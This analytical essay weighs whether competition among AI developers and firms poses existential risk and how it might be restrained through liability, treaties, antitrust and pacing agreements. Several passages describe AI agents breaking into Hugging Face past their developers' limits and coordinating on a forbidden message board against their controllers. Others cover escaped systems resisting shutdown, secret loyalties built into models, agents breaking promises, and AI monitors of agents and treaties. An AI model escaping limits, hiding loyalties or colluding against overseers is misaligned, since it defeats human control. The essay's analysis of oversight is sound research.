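Humanity's survival so far is only limited evidence against existential risk from competition. If competition between industrial firms and states had carried a constant 1.2 per cent annual risk of ending humanity for the past 250 years, people would still have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving, so their survival does not firmly exclude a risk that high. Over the next century, that annual risk would add up to 70 per cent. Counting 5,000 years of competition between states instead lowers the highest plausible risk to about 6 per cent a century. These estimates do not account for the fact that nobody would be here to record it if competition had ended humanity.

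These figures also depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which supporters of the argument deny. Competitors have always needed people as workers, customers and soldiers. A pottery owner could ruin the health of the children he employed, but the trade depended on a new generation of potters.

Working horses are a closer precedent, because tractors and lorries did replace them. Farmers then bred far fewer horses, though few farmers wished them harm. But horses never owned the farms or voted, so their fate is a poor guide to what would happen to people who do both.

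*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to AI Impacts' list, objects that AI only amplifies what people already do, and that the same argument would make electricity an existential risk. But electricity made workers more productive without making them unnecessary. The objection holds if AI does the same, and becomes weaker the more AI replaces people.

AI Impacts' second objection is that AI could calm some contests. For example, AI agents that can respond to an attack might make a nuclear standoff more stable, though they might also make it less stable. Even if AI calmed most contests, the total risk could rise. Suppose ten separate contests each have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, or about 10 per cent in all. If AI cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent in nine of them but raises it to 20 per cent in the tenth, the total roughly doubles, to about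 21 per cent. By the same reasoning, AI could make the world much safer by calming only the most dangerous contest.

Neither objection refutes the argument, but together they mean that its supporters must explain how the harm would become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides a typical catastrophe into six steps. Dangerous AI activity has to affect the real world, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it, damage civilisation as a whole and overwhelm efforts to recover, and the loss then has to be permanent. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. People who disagree moderately about the likelihood of each step can also disagree greatly about the likelihood of the whole sequence. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have a 1.6 per cent chance of occurring. If each had a 90 per cent chance, the figure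 would be 53 per cent.

### A disaster from a system released in haste

The race between developers could lead to a single disaster. Armstrong, Gan and others assume in their models of this race that an unsafe system can cause such a disaster, so the models can show how competition would change the odds but not that the disaster is possible.

For competitive pressure to lead to an existential catastrophe, a developer would have to build a system capable of causing one and release it too early because of its rivals. People would then have to fail to stop the system, and any survivors would have to be unable to rebuild. Extinction is especially hard to bring about. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people are spread across the world in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster.

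The incidents of 2026 support part of this account. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that capable systems can get past the limits their developers set. But people discovered the break-in and stopped the agents, and the damage was limited. An existential disaster would need a system that people could not stop before it did irreparable harm.

Competition could speed up the growth of AI's abilities while leaving less time and money for safeguards. That would widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, although the safeguards might still be good enough if they started with a large margin. There is no agreed way to measure either what AI can do or what people can control.

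### A transfer of control that nobody reverses

The gradual route gives more people a chance to intervene, and more time to do it. Firms may drop human review, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, but the harm would become existential only if owners, voters and courts all failed to restore that review.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, argues that owners would keep their power even if people earned no wages. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year and AI systems do all the work. If the AI systems earn nothing, all 1,000 goes to the people who own the companies, land and machines. If they earn 600, competition between copies should push their pay down towards the cost of running them. They might spend 570 of the 600 on computers that people own, leaving them 30. A government could also tax their earnings at more than 50% and give the money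 to people.

The owners would also have a reason to monitor the AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers companies run by AI and owned by people, argues that a human owner would not want an AI system to spend the company's assets on its own goals.

Supporters of the handover argument reply that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if he loses his pension. Owners can also keep legal title without real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to raise or spend it.

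Duvenaud used the monarchy as an example in his interview with Wiblin, but English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled after an invasion in 1688. This history is better evidence that rivals can take power by force than that owners can lose it without noticing.

The critique's main conclusion is that a small number of people would end up with nearly all the wealth and power. Its author guesses, without a supporting calculation, that if developers learned to make AI do what people want, everyone losing control would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

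If a few hundred owners of capital ruled forever and cared about nobody else, most people would permanently lose their influence. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the owners did with their power and whether they or their heirs might one day share it. Under Bostrom's definition, an existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's chances of a worthwhile future, and a rich and generous oligarchy might not do that.

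### Whether AI systems would act for their users

People might keep more control if each had an AI system that reliably acted on their behalf. A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares an AI system that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, and an independent agent to a sedan chair, whose bearers carry the passenger. On this view, firms could let AI make most decisions without disempowering anyone.

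*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to such systems could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to compete until they lose everything, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and so small a group could reach an agreement.

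The outcome depends largely on whom the AI systems serve. If a government's systems obeyed the president personally, the president would have the means to become a dictator. If they served the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. A company's AI system could likewise serve the company's interests while making its chief executive unnecessary.

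Leaders also ignore good advice, and some might accept a deal that made them rich for life and left others to face the consequences. Even if developers knew how to build trustworthy systems, firms might choose cheaper or more profitable ones. Carlsmith discusses this problem as the alignment tax.

The critique itself develops a version of this argument, which its author found more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 frontier companies and several rival blocs build AI, and hundreds of other firms adapt it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who let AI pursue some worthless goals of its own do better than those who refuse, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so.

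For example, suppose two owners start with 50 each. One hands everything to an AI system, which raises his wealth to 60 and produces another 20 that it uses for its own projects. His share of what people own rises from 50 to 55 per cent, so he has a reason to do it. But people now control only 110 of the total 130, or 85 per cent, down from 100 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which supports one step in this story. But the story also requires people to tolerate an AI system spending their money on useless things for years, and a customer who likes flattery may still object to that.

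### Governments and the speed of adoption

Governments could ban firms from giving up certain kinds of control, as they banned child labour in factories. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay by a co-author of the original paper, replies that people who make this objection often move the problem from one institution to another. If they rely on the state to redistribute money, they have to explain why the state would still serve people who had lost their economic power.

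This is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that every institution would fail. Voters who still had money could defend their political rights, and a government that still answered to them could protect their money. Whether institutions support one another or drag one another down may depend on how well they work when the change begins. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account relies on institutions being responsive enough to correct their mistakes. If institutions are already less responsive than that account assumes, its predictions and proposed remedies need to be reconsidered.

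In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because people, organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety are common in industry, but think ordinary regulation can deal with them. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

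A country that votes every four years would have ten elections in which to correct a change that took 40 years, but perhaps only one if the change took four. Slow adoption helps if people use the time, but it does not prevent a gradual loss of control, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a sudden one.

Existing firms might not need to reorganise themselves, because a new company built around AI could replace one that was slow to change, as in Critch's production web. But the new company would still need licences, premises and customers, which human institutions could withhold. This obstacle is greatest in healthcare, banking and other sectors where mistakes can do serious damage and regulators are already involved. It is smaller for online services, which a new firm can sell to millions of people without building physical facilities.

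*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on the problem until it starts to appear, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. Waiting would be sensible if the early signs were clear and the early steps reversible, but it would be a mistake if the firms that could still operate without AI closed in the meantime.

### When losing ground means losing everything

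The slow loss of values depends on a different assumption, that ruthless rivals can take what everyone else needs to live or outbid them for it. If they can't, people who spend money on art or caring for others end up poorer than those rivals but still survive.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives an extreme example of how people might avoid this. They could shelter in bunkers, or survive as brain scans, while their AI systems competed for them, and then use the winnings as they liked. Keeping people alive would take only a small part of a vastly larger economy. The plan would fail if a rival seized the bunker or if the AI systems kept the winnings.

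Values could also change without anyone taking people's property. According to the critique, people whom AI exploits would do visibly badly, so others would copy those who use it well. People with money would also keep choosing which books, films and companions to pay for. But culture influences what people want, so if AI systems produced most of it, they could change customers' tastes as well as satisfy them. Someone content with his changed tastes may not look like a victim, and others may copy him.

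Observers would also find it hard to tell decay in values from ordinary change. Many people in the past would have regarded modern values as a disaster. A better sign of trouble would be values shifting toward whatever was profitable, even when people had considered the change and rejected it.

### What would make each outcome more or less likely

| Route | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
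| A disaster from a hasty release | Developers release models that failed safety tests because a rival is ahead, or an escaped system keeps running after its developer tries to stop it | Developers keep shelving models that fail, and outside teams can reliably find and stop escaped systems |
| A permanent transfer of control | Firms try to bring back human managers and cannot, or AI-run companies evade court orders | Firms restore human review after mistakes and keep their customers, and voters win a share of AI income as wages fall |
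| A loss of values | AI companies outbid people for land and energy, or governments stop protecting weaker owners | People who spend heavily on leisure and care can still afford what they need, and owners can correct their AI systems' goals |

Researchers could look for the second of these before a crisis. A bank might return its lending decisions to human staff for one week a year and record how long it took to work normally. If that time grew every year, the bank would be getting harder to run without AI, even if its customers noticed nothing wrong. Quick recovery every year would be evidence against the claim that firms cannot go back.

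The first route is harder to test safely, because a decisive test would mean letting the disaster happen. Smaller incidents can show whether escaped systems are becoming harder to stop, but stopping many of them would not prove that people could stop a much more capable system. The third route could take generations, so early changes in prices and property rights would be only weak evidence of the eventual outcome.

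### What experts and the public think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

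One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. With no new safeguards, its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). They put the chance at about 7 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

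These numbers are much less alarming as estimates of existential risk, because the study set a low threshold for a catastrophe. It could mean more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a loss of more than $100 billion, so a financial crash that killed nobody could qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The category also covers only the race to build and deploy AI, not the pressure on ordinary firms to drop human review.

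The experts put the chance that concentration of power would cause a catastrophe at 18 per cent, or 11 per cent if practical precautions were taken. This drop was smaller than the one for competitive dynamics, which fits the view that a few owners might gain control even if developers behaved more carefully. But the comparison is rough, because each expert imagined their own precautions.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some volunteered to take part, and specialists in a risk often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do. AI Impacts reports that the median member of various expert groups often gives a 0.4 to 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. These estimates cover every cause, not just competition, and AI Impacts says none of the groups has shown that it can forecast such speculative events more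 than five years ahead.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in which AI Impacts also tried its arguments on the public, with about 570 Americans taking part in total. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one argument and then estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it.

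The argument from competition was among the least effective at raising people's estimates, as its writers had expected. But the poll was a poor test of any argument. One of the eleven texts was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it the third most compelling. Each text had only about 45 readers, so small differences in the ranking could also be due to chance. The summary of the competition argument also didn't explain how fiercer competition would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

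## Whether competition can be restrained without a greater danger

Governments could limit competition that might do lasting harm, for example by requiring every developer to test its models for longer or every firm to keep people in charge of certain decisions. But whoever enforces these limits needs power over all the competitors, and could misuse it.

### How a restraint changes the payoffs

Suppose two AI developers each have a new model and can either test it for three more months or release it now. If both test, each earns 50. If both rush, accidents and refunds reduce their earnings to 40 each. If only one rushes, it earns 70 and the other earns 10. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without a restraint both rush.

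A ban on rushing adds an expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of catching the offender. The table shows what a developer earns from each choice.

| Expected penalty | If the rival tests | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test 50, rush 70 | Test 10, rush 40 |
| 25 | Test 50, rush 45 | Test 10, rush 15 |
| 35 | Test 50, rush 35 | Test 10, rush 5 |

With a penalty of 25, a developer does best to make the same choice as its rival, so the ban works only if each expects the other to obey. With a penalty above 30, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

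A liability rule makes the developer pay for the harm it causes. If rushing brings a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs other people 4,000, the expected bill is 40, which is enough to stop both developers from rushing. But a company worth 1,000 can pay at most 1,000, so its expected bill is only 10 and it still rushes. Liability therefore deters moderate accidents better than enormous ones, and nobody would be left to enforce it after human extinction.

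A common standard defines what counts as enough testing. It isn't binding by itself, but if business customers refused to buy models that failed it, a developer that rushed might lose 35 in sales, which would deter rushing as effectively as a fine.

Developers could also agree to test and let inspectors check that they do. Each would earn 50 instead of 40, so neither would need the threat of a fine to sign. The agreement would hold only if inspectors found a breach before the developer that cheated had gained a lead its rival could not close.

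These figures also show why a firm might ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. A developer that tests while its rival rushes earns 10 instead of 40, but if a rule makes both test, it earns 50. The pottery owners who petitioned Parliament in the 1860s were in much the same position.

### Two treaties and their results

Chemicals called CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, but they damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. A producer that gave them up alone would have lost its customers to others. The United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and American producers feared further rules that their foreign competitors would escape. In 1986 their trade group endorsed international limits.

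The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs. They later decided to end it almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out and created a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. They have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

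The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018, scientists who sample the air reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable check. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that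 the military was responsible.

The Montreal Protocol worked better than the Biological Weapons Convention for several reasons. Banned gases can be detected in the atmosphere, whereas a weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, so obeying the Protocol did not ruin them. Countries that refused to join it lost trade, while the Soviet Union expected a military advantage from violating the Convention and faced no penalty as long as nobody could prove it.

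AI partly resembles both cases. The largest training runs need huge data centres and specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a data centre is training a more dangerous model, testing an old one or answering customers' questions.

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling about threefold each year, according to an estimate cited in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, a cap on computing power that is barely low enough to prevent a certain model today would have to be 27 times lower in three years. Developers also have no equivalent of the replacement chemicals. A company that slows down can keep selling its existing models, but it has nothing to sell that would make up for losing the lead.

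### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

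Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the number of signatories at 1,224 and pointed out that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among people building AI that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

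Amodei published his own proposal, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal risks, sets out its three steps:

1. **Evaluators inside each company.** Independent experts would have nearly the same access as employees, much as American bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
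2. **Agreement between companies in democratic countries.** They would set checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. **Agreement with other governments.** This would include undemocratic ones, with international inspections to verify that everyone complied.

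The first step would provide the inspectors that any agreement needs. The second may be illegal unless a government helps, and the third would deal with rivals abroad.

### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

America's main competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a promise to develop AI more slowly as a limit on output, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to make it legal. A court would treat companies differently if they paid for safety research together while each set its own timetable. Such an agreement might make every model safer, but the companies would still compete to release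 their models first.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that the lowest bidder might design dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence, holding in effect that the law assumes competition is good and that private groups cannot exempt themselves by claiming that competition is unsafe.

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

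Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements supporting the same idea are weaker evidence than a signed agreement, and the court may find that no agreement existed. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that at the end of October the users were still opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case and go to arbitration.

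AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the request "moat-digging" and suspected that the companies wanted protection from new competitors.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials saw no need for an exemption, because the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. One Department of Justice official offered to meet any developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar policy could let developers tell one another how a model had escaped its controls, but it would not settle whether they could agree on release dates.

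Most of the unnamed experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for rules that suppress competition. Another wanted the government to regulate AI before release, arguing that developers' own incentives had not made them careful enough.

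A law would avoid much of this difficulty, because developers would not have to agree on anything among themselves if a government ordered them all to pass the same test. Companies may also lawfully ask for such an order. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method because it would include those unwilling to cooperate.

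### What governments have done

The American government has already shown that it can stop a release. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar abilities. But these decisions applied to particular models, and a developer could not know in advance that its rivals would face the same treatment.

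On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities, give an internal team the power to verify its safeguards, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, points out that the 308-word document contains no deadlines or penalties and that the companies were already doing most of these things. Without penalties in the accord, the expected penalty in the example of the two developers remains zero. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to make the measures law later, so the accord could still become a common standard.

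States have gone further in some respects. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. That makes it easier to see which developers are cutting corners on safety, but the law does not limit how fast the industry moves. A state's rules also cannot bind a developer that does no business there.

Foreign rivals are the hardest to restrain. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,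 2026).

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told other leaders that day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global rules an enormous risk the day before. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported both remarks. Xi called for China and the US to coordinate against AI's dangers and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The talks ended with a promise of more cooperation but no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

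A channel for reporting accidents doesn't reduce the reward for winning the race, but it could be a useful start, because the ozone treaty also grew out of a weaker one. In 1985 governments promised only to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two years later they agreed to binding limits, but by then they had strong evidence of damage, and producers were close to having substitutes. The United States and China have no similar agreement about how dangerous advanced AI is.

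Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed. Access to chips could serve as an incentive, as trade did in the ozone treaty, but only if China could obtain them by accepting limits that bound both countries. If the United States restricts chips simply to stay ahead, China gains nothing by slowing down.

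### The danger of a single winner

The case against restraining competition is strongest where restraint would leave fewer competitors. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because established companies could afford to comply with the new rules and newcomers could not. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A monopoly could raise prices and slow innovation, but governments have broken up monopolies before. The more serious fear is that a dominant company or state could become too powerful for anyone to break up.

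In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how this could happen. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the idea that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help.

Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, and about secret loyalties that a developer could build into systems it sells to others. They also fear that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into an opponent's computers.

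Competition offers some protection against all three. If an army can buy from several developers, it can use one company's system to look for hidden loyalties in another's. Employees who refuse to help with a plot can take jobs elsewhere and warn people. A president who controls one powerful system may hesitate if courts, legislators and other countries have systems nearly as good. Merging every developer into one national project would remove many of these checks, even if the project tested its models carefully.

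On this view, a single project could be safer in every technical respect and still be a worse choice. Suppose an open race had a 10 per cent chance of ending in irreversible disaster, and a single project had a 3 per cent chance. The single project would be more dangerous if it also brought more than a 7 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen. Nobody knows the real figures, but the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered a catastrophe from concentrated power about as likely as one from competition between developers.

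Carlsmith reaches a similar dilemma by thinking about the distant future. Nobody can make a deal with the actors he compares to locusts, so someone would have to stop them from arising or growing too strong. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus swallowing his children so that they could not overthrow him.

People who favour such control tend to imagine an ideal version of it. The real version might be tyrannical or incompetent, or might stop people from learning and trying new things. Carlsmith still favours some limits, but wants people to face the dangers of those limits openly.

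Dziuda, one of the economists behind the Chicago race model, suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with more resources for those that remain, according to UChicago News. She and her colleagues also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, because it might encourage private firms to be more careful. Both ideas address the race to finish first, but they could increase the danger of a coup unless other institutions could inspect the remaining developers and had comparable AI of their own.

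However, an open race may not keep power divided, because the winner could gain so large an advantage that it has no serious rivals. Racing would then carry both the risk of an accident and the risk of a single dominant developer. A rule that kept several developers at similar levels of capability might reduce both risks.

### Rules that leave many firms in place

The government could restrain AI developers without choosing which ones may compete. It could require any developer whose model reached a certain level of ability to pass the same safety tests before going further, and exempt firms with less capable models.

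MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that data centres and the supply of chips should be spread across democratic countries, and that many parties should have access to the most capable AI. They think that agreements to share power have to come early, because a country or company has a reason to accept one as insurance only while it is unsure of winning.

If more people have access to a model, some might use it to make weapons or attack computer networks. One compromise would be to let many customers and public bodies use a model once it has passed its tests, while closely monitoring the few developers able to train the next one. Davidson and colleagues also want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and clear rules against using AI to help anyone seize power.

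The rules would have to avoid unintentionally driving small firms out of the market. A $20 million audit is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. To protect both safety and competition, a government could pay for part of the audit or charge developers according to their revenue.

It also matters who chooses the auditor. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Whatever Accenture's standards are, this resembles credit rating, where a company that wants a good rating pays the agency that rates it.

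In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. But it is good evidence that competitors can stay in business under stricter inspection, at least when inspectors know what to measure, which they often do not for advanced AI.

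Under rules of this kind, developers would still compete in everything the tests did not cover. The rules would also need courts and legislators strong enough to stop a government from using the inspectors against its opponents. Compared with a single project, such rules would carry a somewhat greater risk of accidents but a smaller risk of tyranny.

### Whether AI can help people cooperate

Many agreements fail because cheating is hard to detect, and AI could make it easier to detect. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July, hundreds of AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they were not supposed to use, according to Holland & Knight. People could not have read them all as they appeared, but another AI system could have. If it had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless messages, a small team could have checked the roughly 700 false alarms.

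The best evidence that fast monitoring helps competitors cooperate comes from pricing. Petrol stations in Germany seem to have kept their margins high by using software that could respond quickly to one another's prices. A safety agreement could work the same way, with each developer slowing down as long as it could see that the others had. But developers keep their training runs secret, while petrol prices are public, so inspectors would need access to the developers' records and a way to tell whether the records were complete.

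AI might also help people negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build negotiation tools before they are urgently needed. A program could search thousands of possible agreements for one that suits every side, or compare two companies' secret plans without revealing either to the other.

The evidence from simulated businesses is mixed so far. AI agents quickly agreed on prices, but often broke their promises when that was more profitable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also cooperated, but against the interests of the people who were supposed to control them. AI systems' skill at making agreements helps people only if the systems are acting on their behalf.

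Even good AI tools may not make leaders decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. AI could prepare options in minutes, but people would still need time to understand them and persuade their own governments.

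The most ambitious idea is to use AI to make promises binding. Two developers could each inspect a program to check that it treated them equally, then give it control of their data centres so that it could stop any training run above an agreed limit. They might be able to check a simple program that measures computing power, but not a large AI model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so neither developer could be sure that the other had not hidden an exception in it.

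Developers could test the monitoring before relying on it for a treaty. Two developers could let the same AI system read their training records for six months while an outside team secretly planted fake breaches, some carefully disguised. If the system found nearly all the breaches within days, an agreement to slow down would be much easier to enforce. If it missed the disguised ones, developers that kept to the agreement would have little protection against a developer that broke it.
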